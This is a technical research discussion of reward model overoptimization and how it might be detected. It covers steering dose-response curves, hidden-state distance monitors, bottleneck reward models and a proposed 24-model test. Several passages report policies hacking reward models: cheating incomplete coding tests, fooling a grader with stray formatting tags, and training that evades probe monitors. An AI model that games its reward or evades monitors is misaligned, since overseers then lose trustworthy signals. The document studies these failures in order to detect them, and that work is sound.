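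In this formula, the peak's position depends on q as well as on the linear range. If b and m₀ are zero, the linear range ends at m = ℓ · √(0.9^(−1/q) − 1), where the response falls 10% below its initial straight line, and the response peaks at m = ℓ/√(2q − 1). The linear range ends 27% of the way to the peak when q is 0.75, 33% when q is 1 and 40% when q is 2. When q is ½, the formula becomes the curve that normalization alone produces, which levels off without falling. Below ½, the response keeps rising. Two systems could therefore have the same linear range, while one peaks soon after it and the other never peaks. If reward models behave this way, linear range will predict the onset of overoptimization only among models whose scores also decay similarly far outside that range.

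### Potency and maximum effect

In pharmacology, a drug's potency is how small a dose produces half its maximum effect, and its efficacy is how large that maximum is. The July 2026 study *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* applied this distinction to steering in two settings, ordinary chat and an agent setup in which the model uses tools over several turns. It covered eight combinations of model and steering task across six models, with about 200 test items per combination. It fitted a four-parameter, S-shaped logistic curve for each setting and compared the midpoints.

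The midpoint, the steering strength that produced half the maximum response, often differed between chat and agent settings. For one task, Qwen2.5-7B needed a strength of 33.0 in chat and 20.6 as an agent, while Llama-3.1-8B needed 4.8 in chat and 5.9 as an agent. The fitted maximum responses differed by at most 0.013 between settings in the six combinations that passed the study's validity checks. The study does not conclude that efficacy was equal, because some responses had reached a floor and could not have changed further.

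In all five combinations examined, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect was above 1 at some steering strengths and below 1 at others. For OLMo-2-7B, it ranged from 3.88 to 0.59. If effects were proportional to strength in both settings, the ratio would be the same at every strength. A researcher who tested only one strength could have concluded that steering affects agents more than chat or less, depending on the strength.

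The study excluded another result for OLMo-2-7B, which shows how fitting a saturating curve can mislead. When the model acted as an agent, its response rose to 0.995 at strength 30 and fell to about zero at 43, where only 1% of outputs were coherent. A logistic curve cannot rise and then fall, so the fit put the midpoint at 37, in the middle of the collapse. That midpoint was 20 units higher than in chat, while the midpoint read directly from the data was about 4 units lower than in chat. Fitting a saturating curve to gold reward would create the same problem past the peak.

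### What carries over to reward models

The leveling off at very large doses carries over almost exactly. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that as the strength grows, a transformer's output approaches a limit that depends on the steering vector but not on the prompt. In experiments on eleven language models, prediction error rose with the square of the strength at first and then leveled off, as their theory predicts. A reward model with a final RMS normalization also levels off under large edits, and the ceiling formula gives the level. If an edit moves the state further and further along v, the score approaches

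√H · ‖w ⊙ γ‖ · cos(angle between v and w ⊙ γ)

for every response. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 in size, so with a ceiling of 64 the score would end up about one point from zero. Where a score settles under very large edits therefore reveals something about the direction and the readout, but nothing about the response.

The need for a sensible unit of dose also carries over from activation steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, because a fixed strength can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. In a 2-billion-parameter model studied in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), that length rose from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24, where the same grid of strengths led to incoherent output. But dividing by length does not make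 models fully comparable. In the study of chat and agents, it reduced the spread in midpoints across models from a factor of 479 to 22.

The distinction between potency and maximum effect also applies to gold reward. If one reward model yields more gold reward than another at a dose of 20 nats, its peak may be higher, or its peak may just occur at a different dose. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring gold reward over a range of doses.

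An oversteered language model writes obvious nonsense, but a reward model returns an ordinary-looking number for any hidden state, so its output doesn't show when it has been oversteered. Steering may also change activations by different amounts than a policy does, since a policy can only affect them through the text it chooses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that a steering vector scaled to match the natural change in activations between tasks had almost no effect, and that the vectors that did change the model's answers were much larger. Steering curves may therefore mostly describe activation changes that no change of text would produce.

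Reward training and steering may be more alike inside the model being trained. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the gains of six image generators that other teams had tuned with reinforcement learning, by adding constant vectors to the original models. Using the same vectors for every prompt recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward. Vectors computed by averaging the change in activations recovered only 12% to 79%. If the same is true of reward models' hidden states, the average difference between optimized and reference responses could miss directions that matter for the score. But the experiment used activations from image generators, not reward models, so it is only a reason to test several directions.

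Evidence is mixed on whether internal measurements can predict a dose–response curve. *Look Before You Steer* found that how densely a feature's neighbors are packed predicts the strength needed to steer with it, though the relationship weakened toward the output layer. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between steering success and the separation between encouraging and discouraging examples across their 50 behaviors. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* tested a predictor of how far the curve's midpoint would move between chat and agent settings. The predictor ranked the first four models perfectly, and the ranking remained perfect when a fifth was added. For the next model, Gemma-3-12B, it predicted a higher midpoint for the agent than for chat, but the agent's measured midpoint was 38% lower.

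## Tracking the policy's responses in the reward model's hidden space

A researcher can record the reward model's hidden states for the policy's responses as the policy trains, without editing those states. This can show when the responses leave the region where the reference policy's responses lie, though it doesn't measure linear range. If the comparisons used responses from the reference policy, that is also roughly the region where the comparisons constrain the score.

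### Distance and the outlier share

1. Run the reward model on a set of reference responses, and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their hidden states.
2. At intervals during training, sample responses from the policy and run the same reward model on them.
3. For each response, with hidden state h, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).
4. Record the outlier share, which is the share of responses whose squared distance exceeds a threshold that only 1% of reference responses should exceed.

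The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes the sum of k squared independent standard normal variables. The squared distance follows this distribution if the reference hidden states are normally distributed in k dimensions. In two dimensions, the chance of exceeding a value x is exp(−x/2), so the 1% threshold is 2 · log 100, or about 9.21.

Suppose each hidden state has only two entries, x and y. Over the reference responses, the entries are uncorrelated and average zero, with standard deviations of 2 for x and 0.5 for y. The squared distance of a state (x, y) is then (x/2)² + (y/0.5)².

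| State | Ordinary distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Reference responses farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4.0 | 4.00 | 13.5% |
| (3, 1) | 3.2 | 6.25 | 4.4% |
| (0, 2) | 2.0 | 16.00 | 0.03% |

Only (0, 2) is an outlier, although it is the closest to the mean in ordinary distance.

The outlier share can be misleading when all responses drift together. The next table assumes that training shifts every hidden state by the same vector, whose Mahalanobis length is D.

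| D | Outlier share, 2 dimensions | Outlier share, 128 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 4% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 55% | 4% |
| 4 | 87% | 9% |
| 6 | over 99% | 40% |
| 8 | over 99% | 86% |

The share stays low and then rises steeply even though D grows at a constant rate, so a steep rise alone isn't evidence that the policy's behavior changed suddenly. The rise also comes much later in 128 dimensions, because ordinary variation in the other 127 makes the shift harder to detect.

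D is more sensitive to this kind of drift than the outlier share is. With 1,000 responses in 128 dimensions, sampling error adds only about 0.13 to the estimate of D², so a shift of 1 would be easy to detect even when the outlier share had barely changed. The outlier share works better when a few responses move far and the rest stay put. If 5% of responses moved by 15, D would be only 0.75, but the outlier share would rise from 1% to about 6%.

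### A reward model with a bottleneck

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use this procedure with an unusual kind of reward model. It compresses each response into a short code of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. For each number, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation and draws the number from that normal distribution. A small second network turns the code into a score. Training minimizes

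−log P(preferred over rejected) + b · (KL of preferred code + KL of rejected code),

where each KL term measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard normal, and b is a weight that the team recommends setting to 0.1.

The penalty on a number with mean a and standard deviation t is ½(a² + t² − 1) − log t nats. It is zero if the number doesn't depend on the text (a = 0, t = 1), and 2.3 nats if a is 2 and t is 0.5. A reward model whose output didn't depend on the text would have a Bradley–Terry loss of log 2, or 0.69. At the optimum, the average penalty on the codes for a pair therefore cannot exceed 0.69/0.1 = 6.9 nats, or about 3.5 nats per response. That leaves little room for features that don't help predict preferences.

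Length helps predict preferences in many datasets, so the bottleneck may retain information about length. In practice, Miao and colleagues found that policies trained against the bottleneck model wrote substantially shorter answers than policies trained against an ordinary reward model.

They used PPO to train policies from Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4 then labeled the policies' responses as hacked, meaning that they exploit the reward model, or normal. On all fifteen datasets and with all four models, the hacked responses were much farther from the reference responses in the space of codes, while the normal ones stayed close to them. They also tried Euclidean and cosine distance for Llama2-7B on one dataset, but neither separated the two groups clearly. This suggests that hacked responses move in directions in which reference responses hardly vary.

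Some of the separation may come from how the team prepared the data. They applied a mapping to the codes that makes hacked responses stand out more. They also discarded reference responses far from the center to make the rest closer to normally distributed. This shrinks Σ and makes ordinary responses look more unusual. In two dimensions, removing the outermost 5% would make the 1% threshold flag about 2% of ordinary reference responses. The team also fitted a single mean and covariance to all prompts in a dataset, which can hide movement on any one prompt.

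### The pattern did not appear in ordinary reward models

Miao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the hidden space of a standard reward model and did not find it. The responses were more scattered there, and outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. The team concludes that the outlier share and the penalty described below apply only to the bottleneck model's codes. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also reported that reward models without a bottleneck did not show the pattern.

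This is a serious limit because most reward models have no bottleneck. In those models, D can still serve as a unit of dose, but these results are not evidence that any particular distance marks the start of overoptimization. A response could be far from the reference responses because its subject is unusual, and a hacked response could lie among them. The evidence for this limit is a visual comparison of the two spaces, so a numerical test might find a weaker relationship.

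A developer with an ordinary reward model could train a bottleneck model on the same comparisons and use it only as a monitor. Miao and colleagues took a similar approach when they used the bottleneck model's hidden space to track policies trained against standard reward models. But the monitor is a different network, so its hidden states can't be used to find where the ordinary model's score stops being linear.

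### Are GPT-4's labels good enough?

Miao and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to label a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. They cite one of their earlier studies as evidence that such labels agree closely with human standards.

These failures are blatant, and such text would probably produce unusual activations in almost any network. The criteria leave out flattery, confident false statements and padding that doesn't repeat itself, which are harder to notice and may look much more like normal answers. So the labels are a reasonable test of whether distance detects degenerate text, but not of whether it detects overoptimization in general.

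GPT-4's labels are even less suitable for locating onset, because a response can be worse than the reference policy's without meeting any of the three criteria. Average quality could therefore peak and start to fall before GPT-4 labeled any response as hacked. A separate gold model would be a better standard. The 2024 experiments used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to score a policy with 1.4 billion. Gold reward fell late in training with an ordinary proxy but kept rising with a bottleneck proxy, even when the team deliberately reversed a quarter of the preference labels.

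### Does the outlier share rise before quality falls?

The outlier share can predict the onset of overoptimization only if it rises before quality peaks. Miao and colleagues report that the share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, and that policies trained against standard reward models won fewer GPT-4 comparisons with the reference policy late in training. They link the rise in the share to the appearance of outliers, which is true by definition, but not to the peak in win rate. Their findings therefore don't establish whether the share rose before, with or after the fall in quality.

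The drift table gives one reason to expect a late warning from the outlier share. In an ordinary reward model with 128 dimensions, a policy could gain up to 3 standard deviations of proxy reward, nearly as much as best-of-1,000, while the outlier share was still about 4%. However, the trained policies' normal responses stayed close to the reference responses, which suggests that only a minority moved far. In that case, the outlier share would rise sooner.

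Early stopping provides some indirect evidence. For Llama2-7B, Miao and colleagues used the outlier share to decide when to stop training against a standard reward model. The resulting policy did substantially better than one trained to the end, and better than one trained with a KL penalty. The outlier share therefore rose early enough to be useful, but it could still have risen after the peak. Under the best-of-n formula, gold reward at x times the peak dose is x(2 − x) times its maximum. A run that continues to 1.8 times the peak dose keeps 36% of the maximum, while one stopped at 1.4 times keeps 84%, more than twice as much, even though it stopped after overoptimization began.

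The share rose sharply late in training when the training setting b was below 0.1, but stayed low when b was 0.1 or higher. The win rate was highest at b = 0.1. A low share does not by itself mean the policy is good, because a policy that never changed would have the lowest share.

### Penalizing distance

Miao and colleagues also subtract the distance from the reward during training, so that the policy maximizes the average of

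r − η · (Mahalanobis distance),

with η set to 0.1. They justify this with a worst-case argument. Suppose that the score is w · h, with h measured from the reference mean, and that the correct weights w′ are known only to satisfy (w′ − w)ᵀ Σ (w′ − w) ≤ B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest score that any such weights could give the response is

w · h − √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h).

This is the proxy reward minus a multiple of the distance. The possible error grows in proportion to the distance, so there is no particular point where its growth changes.

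The argument assumes a linear readout, but the bottleneck model scores its codes with a nonlinear network. It also assumes that the comparisons contain the reference policy's responses. In these experiments, the comparisons came from Anthropic's public datasets, while the reference policies were trained on separate chatbot conversations. The argument is better read as a motivation for the penalty than as a proof that it works.

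Under the same linear assumption, the penalty sets no maximum distance from the reference mean. If the score rises by g per unit of distance along a straight line from that mean, the penalized score rises by g − η per unit, however far the response has moved. With η at 0.1, the penalty blocks movement in directions where g is below 0.1 and never stops it in the others. It should therefore mainly discourage changes that earn little reward, such as the accidental ones that accumulate in reinforcement learning.

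For Llama2-7B, the table compares the policy trained with both the bottleneck model and the distance penalty with four alternatives. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that this policy won and lost, as judged by GPT-4, and the rest are ties.

| Alternative | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, no penalty | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 28.6 / 27.6 | 41.3 / 18.1 |
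| Bottleneck, KL penalty | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 | 40.6 / 18.6 | 31.5 / 27.3 |
| Standard, no penalty | 59.8 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 6.4 | 56.0 / 11.5 | 67.4 / 6.3 |
| Standard, KL penalty | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 | 45.5 / 17.4 | 47.3 / 12.6 |

Anthropic-Helpful and AlpacaFarm contain mostly ordinary requests, and the other two datasets test safety. The distance penalty made little difference on ordinary requests, where the bottleneck alone already prevented any visible decline. It helped more on the safety datasets, where the policy trained without it still got somewhat worse late in training. Its advantage over a KL penalty, however, was larger on ordinary requests. GPT-4's bias toward long answers is unlikely to explain these results, because the distance penalty made answers shorter.

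The outlier share also stayed low under the penalty, but this is weak evidence that the policy had stopped exploiting the reward model, because the penalty trains the policy to reduce the same distance that the share is based on. Win rates and GPT-4's labels are more independent checks.

In one case, held-out accuracy failed to predict the outcome of training. For Llama2-7B, the standard reward model ranked 73.62% of Anthropic-Helpful pairs correctly, and the bottleneck model 73.72%. Yet without any penalty, the policy trained against the bottleneck model won 58.5% of comparisons on that dataset and lost 13.9%. Accuracy on other kinds of data was somewhat more informative. The bottleneck model was more accurate on all four outside benchmarks with every language model, by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points.

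### Spread in the length of hidden states

The length of the hidden state is simpler to track than Mahalanobis distance. Hong and colleagues attribute poor generalization to the spread in these lengths. They found that the length of the readout's weight vector, w, stayed near 1 throughout training. Larger reward gaps between two responses must therefore come from the hidden states, either through greater distance between them or through closer alignment of their difference with w. The distance grew steadily during training and became more variable. In Llama and Qwen models, the final normalization fixes the hidden state's length except for the effect of the learned gains, so length is a rough summary of direction.

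To test generalization, the team trained six reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 comparisons of responses from 17 language models, labeled by a gold model. They then tested the reward models on new responses to the training prompts, on unseen prompts, on responses from four unseen language models, and on unseen prompts and models together. Agreement with the gold model fell most when the response style was unfamiliar. In one example, Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.705 on unseen prompts and 0.587 when the responses also came from unseen models. If there are no ties, the reward model ordered 85% of pairs as the gold model did in the first case and 79% in the second. This matters for overoptimization because training also changes the policy's response style.

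Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a small multiple of the squared average score in each training batch to the loss. Hong and colleagues describe it as restraining scores of extreme size, but its gradient is the same for every score in the batch. A pair scoring 10 and −10 adds nothing to the average. Over random batches of B pairs, the term equals on average

(overall average score)² + (variance of the pairs' average scores) / B.

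It therefore restrains differences in score between prompts, which comparisons leave free, and puts no direct pressure on the lead within a pair.

Whatever the mechanism, the regularized models had a narrower spread of lengths and agreed best with the gold model in all four tests. The evidence that a wide spread causes poor generalization is more mixed. As the explanation predicts, a loss that pushes leads higher gave consistently lower accuracy. A loss that stops increasing leads beyond a fixed margin sometimes did better than Bradley–Terry. But dividing out the size of the scores should also have helped, and it did worse in every test.

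Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one regularized and one unregularized. Gold reward stopped improving halfway through training with the unregularized model but kept rising with the regularized one. They suggest that the unregularized model's signal was poor at high scores, where hidden states tend to have large norms. This is the closest their work comes to connecting hidden states with the onset of overoptimization, but it compares only two reward models.

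At 8 billion parameters, they also measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions the hidden states occupy. The ordinary model's effective rank rose from 23.3 on training data to 33.8 on an unseen benchmark, while the regularized model's barely changed, from 33.5 to 33.6. On that benchmark, at the strength they chose for policy training, the regularizer raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 52.1% but lowered it on easy ones from 88.4% to 85.0%, so the overall score was almost unchanged. The policy trained against the regularized model wrote answers 39% shorter than the one trained against the ordinary model, and won 9.0% of length-adjusted comparisons, up from 8.4%. The ordinary model was another team's released version, so training differences other than the regularizer may have contributed.

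### Signals from the policy's own hidden states

A researcher could also examine the policy's own hidden states. Huang, Xia and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states in the policy than responses with different labels, especially in deep layers. The reward model also gave closer scores to pairs of responses with more similar hidden states.

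They feed these hidden states into the reward model and gradually give them more weight as training proceeds. They also retrain the reward model's scoring layers after each policy update. This raised win rates on a standard chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. The method is designed to improve the score, not to detect overoptimization. The new training pairs are the responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest, so they can help it adapt as the policy's responses move into new regions, but they add no information about what people prefer there. Retraining also changes how scores and hidden states relate, so a linear range measured at the start may no longer hold.

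Another drawback of measuring with the policy's hidden states is that they change whenever training changes the policy's weights. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) studied this in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* using probes, small classifiers that read a concept from a network's activations. They used the probes' scores to train models away from unwanted behavior, such as cheating on tasks. The original probe stayed largely reliable unless the gradient flowed through its score, which let training lower the score by altering the activations directly. In that case, the probe became much less accurate. Refitting a linear probe on the trained model's activations recovered the concept in most settings.

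Refitting the probe works when the concept has moved to a different direction. If the direction has rotated by 60 degrees, the old probe picks up only half of the signal, while a new one can pick up all of it. Fel and colleagues also describe cases where the concept disappears from the layer or remains only in a form that no linear probe can read. For example, an activation might be 0 when the concept is absent and either 1 or −1, with equal probability, when it is present. Its average is 0 in both cases, but its square is 1 only when the concept is present. These experiments used the probe as a training signal, so they don't show how quickly a probe would lose accuracy if training used only the reward.

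A frozen reward model always produces the same hidden state for the same text, so the mean and covariance from the start of training remain valid to the end. One of Fel and colleagues' experiments supports using a frozen network to process the policy's text. Rewards from a fixed direction in a frozen copy of the initial policy reduced harmful behavior more, at equal usefulness, than rewards from probes that the team kept updating, and they left the trained policy easier to monitor. But the policy can still learn to write text that the frozen network represents incorrectly.

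## Testing whether these measurements predict the peak

Two invented cases show why overoptimization might not begin where responses leave the reward model's linear range, even if researchers measure that range perfectly.

### A reward model that never bends

Suppose a reward model's score depends on one feature of a response, such as its length. Let x be the response's position along that feature's direction in hidden space, in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The score equals x everywhere, so the linear range is infinite. Gold reward rises with x at first and then falls:

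gold reward = ax − bx².

If x is normally distributed under the reference policy, exponential tilting moves its mean from 0 to m and leaves its standard deviation at 1. The average of x² becomes m² + 1, so average gold reward is am − b(m² + 1). It started at −b, so the gain is am − bm². Because KL divergence is m²/2, m equals √2 · d, and

gain = √2·a·d − 2b·d² = d(α − βd), with α = √2·a and β = 2b.

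Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to best-of-n. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, gold reward peaks at m = 3, which is 4.5 nats, with a gain of 0.9. Halving b moves the peak to 18 nats, and doubling it moves the peak to 1.1 nats. The reward model is the same in all three cases, so measuring its linearity could not distinguish them.

Comparisons could, if they came from the right responses. The gold rewards of two responses at x₁ and x₂ differ by

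(x₁ − x₂) · (a − b(x₁ + x₂)),

so the reward model ranks the pair wrongly exactly when its average position is above a/(2b), which is also the value of m at the peak. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, this happens in about 1 in 90,000 random pairs from the reference policy, but in half of all pairs from the tilted policy at the peak. A developer who looked only at ordinary held-out pairs would see almost perfect accuracy.

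The curve is invented, but something like it is plausible. It gives gold reward a left skew (skewness −0.96) because high values of x add less quality than low values take away. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold rewards of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. This is only weak evidence for such a curve, because many other things can produce a left skew.

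### A reward model that learned the bend

Now suppose quality rises with x up to 2 and then stays flat, and the comparisons include enough responses beyond 2 for the reward model to learn this. Its score is then x or 2, whichever is smaller. Starting from an average response, the score falls 10% short of its first-order prediction at x = 2.2. Gold reward levels off at almost the same point, so linear range would locate the start of the plateau very well.

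However, the proxy gives all responses beyond x = 2 the same score, so stronger tilting only brings the policy closer to the reference policy restricted to those responses. They make up 2.3% of the reference policy's responses, so the KL divergence never exceeds 3.8 nats. The average x never exceeds 2.4, whereas with a straight-line score it would reach 6 at 18 nats. If quality fell again beyond x = 4, only the straight-line score would push the policy well into that region. Linear range works as a warning here only because the reward model already contains the information the warning is supposed to provide.

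### Longer linear range could mean earlier or later onset

In these two cases, the reward model with the longer linear range is the one that a policy can overoptimize. The opposite can happen when the curvature is an error. Suppose that a second feature, z, is independent of x and also normally distributed. Extreme values of z make a response worse, but the reward model scores them higher:

gold reward = x − 0.5z²

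proxy reward = x + cz².

Tilting by exp(m · proxy reward) raises the average x to m and the variance of z to 1/(1 − 2cm). Gold reward peaks at m = (1 − √c)/(2c).

| c | Linear range along an equal mix of x and z | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 6.3 nats |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 1.2 nats |

Here the reward model with the longer linear range peaks later. A real set of reward models could include both curvature learned from the data and accidental curvature. More training data could shorten the linear range by teaching the model a real bend, or lengthen it by removing a false one. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a longer linear range goes with an earlier or later peak. If the two effects cancel, researchers could find no correlation even though linearity matters a great deal in individual reward models.

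Under best-of-n, linear range has no direct effect on the peak at all. Khalaf and colleagues derive an exact condition for the n at which true reward peaks:

∫₀¹ g(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where u is a response's percentile by proxy reward and g(u) is the average true reward at that percentile. The factor 1 + n·log u is positive only above the percentile exp(−1/n), which at n = 100 means the top 1%. Raising n helps as long as responses above that percentile outweigh the ones below it. The condition depends only on how the proxy ranks responses, so reshaping the scores without changing their order would alter the linear range but not the peak. Linear range can therefore predict a best-of-n peak only if both depend on something else, such as how well the training data cover high-scoring responses.

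In reinforcement learning, the size of the scores does matter. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to write. The minimum time to reach a given gain in either proxy or true reward scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance a thousandfold makes that minimum ten times as long. With a saturated reward model, overoptimization could therefore appear to begin late when measured in training steps, even if gold reward peaks at the usual KL divergence.

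### The nearest published evidence

No published study appears to have measured linearity or saturation in a set of reward models and also recorded where gold reward peaks for each one, but the search for such studies was limited.

The closest work looks at how sharply reward changes when the policy changes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that policies often exploit narrow spikes in the proxy. Suppose that two similar responses can differ in true reward by at most ε, but their proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is greater than ε. If a fraction P of the policy's response pairs are like this, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

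2 · (σ(K) − σ(ε))² · P,

where σ is the logistic function. With K = 2, ε = 0.5 and P = 10%, that is 0.013, which is small next to the 0.69 that a reward model gets by guessing.

They tested this on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter policy and a separate gold model. During training they tracked three measures: the size of the policy's gradient, the largest drop in proxy reward across 32 random changes to the policy's weights, and the reward model's loss on the policy's latest summaries, using labels from the gold model. The training method periodically reset the reference policy to the current one. After each reset, the gradient spiked, then fell once the reward stabilized, and the other two measures fell with it. In another experiment, a small language model graded answers to school math problems. The gradient grew as the policy began to fool the grader with stray brackets and formatting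 tags. Penalizing large gradients raised final accuracy from 20.7% to 41.0%, compared with 24.2% for a KL penalty.

This is good evidence that a quantity computed without gold labels can follow a reward model's accuracy during training. It is not evidence about linear range, because the measurements are of the policy's gradient rather than the reward model's hidden states, and because they capture steepness, and a steep score can still be perfectly linear. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a proxy might have maxima that are flat but wrong, where a small gradient would be misleading. Razin and colleagues' result supports this concern, because a saturated score produces small gradients whether or not it is correct.

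Other researchers have looked for early signs of overoptimization in the policy. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models against an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the full set peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. At each checkpoint, the team asked the model whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it might exploit them. Models became better at answering these questions before they began to cheat often, and higher scores on these questions predicted more cheating later, even at checkpoints where cheating was still rare. Because the reward came from running code, the study had no reward model whose linearity could be measured.

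### A test with 24 reward models

The data-size experiment by Aouad and colleagues already has most of what a direct test needs. A version that adds hidden-state measurements could go as follows:

1. Train 24 reward models on labels from one gold model, using every combination of three sizes (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters), four amounts of data (5,000, 20,000, 80,000 and 300,000 comparisons) and two levels of regularization, with and without a penalty on squared scores.
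2. Sample one shared pool of 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, about a million in all, and score it with every reward model.
3. On separate prompts, measure each reward model's linear range at one chosen layer. Use the direction from the average reference response to the average best-of-64 response, and express the distance in Mahalanobis units. Also record how much the slope has fallen at a few fixed distances.
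4. Find the smallest n at which best-of-n responses from the pool have moved, on average, as far as the linear range in that direction. This is the predicted onset, and its KL divergence follows from n.
5. Publish the predictions, then score the pool with the gold model and find where gold reward peaks for each reward model.

Steps 3 and 4 need no gold scores, so the team can fix its predictions before anyone sees a peak. This is important because linear range can be measured in many ways. Five layers, four directions and two error thresholds would give 40 versions, and about two of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The team should name one version in advance as the main test and treat the others as exploratory.

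The reward models all choose from the same pool of responses, so differences between their peaks can't come from sampling. The policy should also stay the same throughout, since Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly. The type of readout should stay the same too. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models that have a linear readout with ones that compute the score from a language model's own log-probabilities. With the same data and starting model, the second type was less accurate on paraphrased and translated responses. A later test could vary the readout.

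The team should report intervals as well as point estimates for flat peaks. A bootstrap can provide these intervals. Each round draws 128 prompts with replacement from the original 128 and recomputes all 24 gold curves and their peaks, and the team repeats this a few thousand times. Resampling whole prompts is better than resampling responses because gold curves differ so much between prompts. The same draws give an interval for the correlation between predicted and measured onset. They don't measure how much a peak would move if the team retrained the reward model, so the team should also train two extra copies of each of the 24 reward models with different random seeds.

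Some reward models may have no peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals true reward plus a constant and so ranks every response correctly. Other reward models may peak at an n too large to test with the pool. Estimates are unreliable when n is close to the pool's size, so a sensible limit is n = 4,096, or 7.3 nats. A reward model whose gold curve is still rising at that limit can count as "later than 7.3 nats" and tie for last place in a rank correlation. If many reward models tie, the test will have little power. That is a serious risk, because Wang and colleagues saw no fall in gold reward up to n = 256 with proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters. A pilot with the smallest and largest reward models would show whether the test needs weaker proxies or a bigger pool.

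### Simple predictors to beat

The test should compare linear range with at least four simpler predictors.

If the KL divergence at the peak grows as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as the data-size law suggests, then the number of comparisons alone would predict much of the variation in the peak before training. Data size could also make the test appear to succeed when it hasn't. If more data both delays the peak and lengthens the linear range, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. The design includes 12 pairs of reward models that differ only in regularization, so data size can't explain differences within a pair.

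**Validation loss and accuracy.** Gao and colleagues' evidence for validation loss as a predictor was weak. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a stronger relationship for accuracy. They trained ten reward models from one language model, reversing a different share of the labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. They measured how much optimizing a proxy raised the gold reward, as a share of the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. The rank correlation between this share and accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy probably does unusually well here because the reward models differed mainly in label noise. Even so, policies trained against equally accurate reward models could turn out quite differently.

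The choice of test pairs also affects how well accuracy predicts overoptimization. For PPO, Wen and colleagues got better predictions from pairs of top and average responses, while for best-of-n, pairs of average and poor responses worked better. The PPO result fits the straight-line case, where only comparisons of high-scoring responses reveal the peak. Accuracy on high-scoring pairs should therefore be one of the predictors, although measuring it requires new labels.

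**Ensemble disagreement.** The extra copies of each reward model form a small ensemble, like those in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. If their scores diverge as n grows, the training data have probably stopped constraining those scores. But copies that all learned the same linear function would agree at every dose, even far past the peak.

Larger proxies peaked later in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but size is a less reliable guide across families of reward models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs that each contained a good response and a response written to exploit reward models. The models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and the largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

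*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes another alternative signal of reward hacking under best-of-n sampling, the reward model's calibration among its highest-scoring responses.

The team can leave out one reward model at a time, predict the logarithm of its KL divergence at the peak from the simple predictors, and see whether adding linear range reduces the error. With only 24 reward models, the team should choose at most three or four simple predictors, in advance.

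### How strong a relationship 24 reward models can reveal

With 24 reward models, an observed rank correlation has to be at least about 0.41, positive or negative, to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.41, the test would miss it about half the time. The true correlation would have to be about 0.55 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 0.58 after adjusting for three other predictors.

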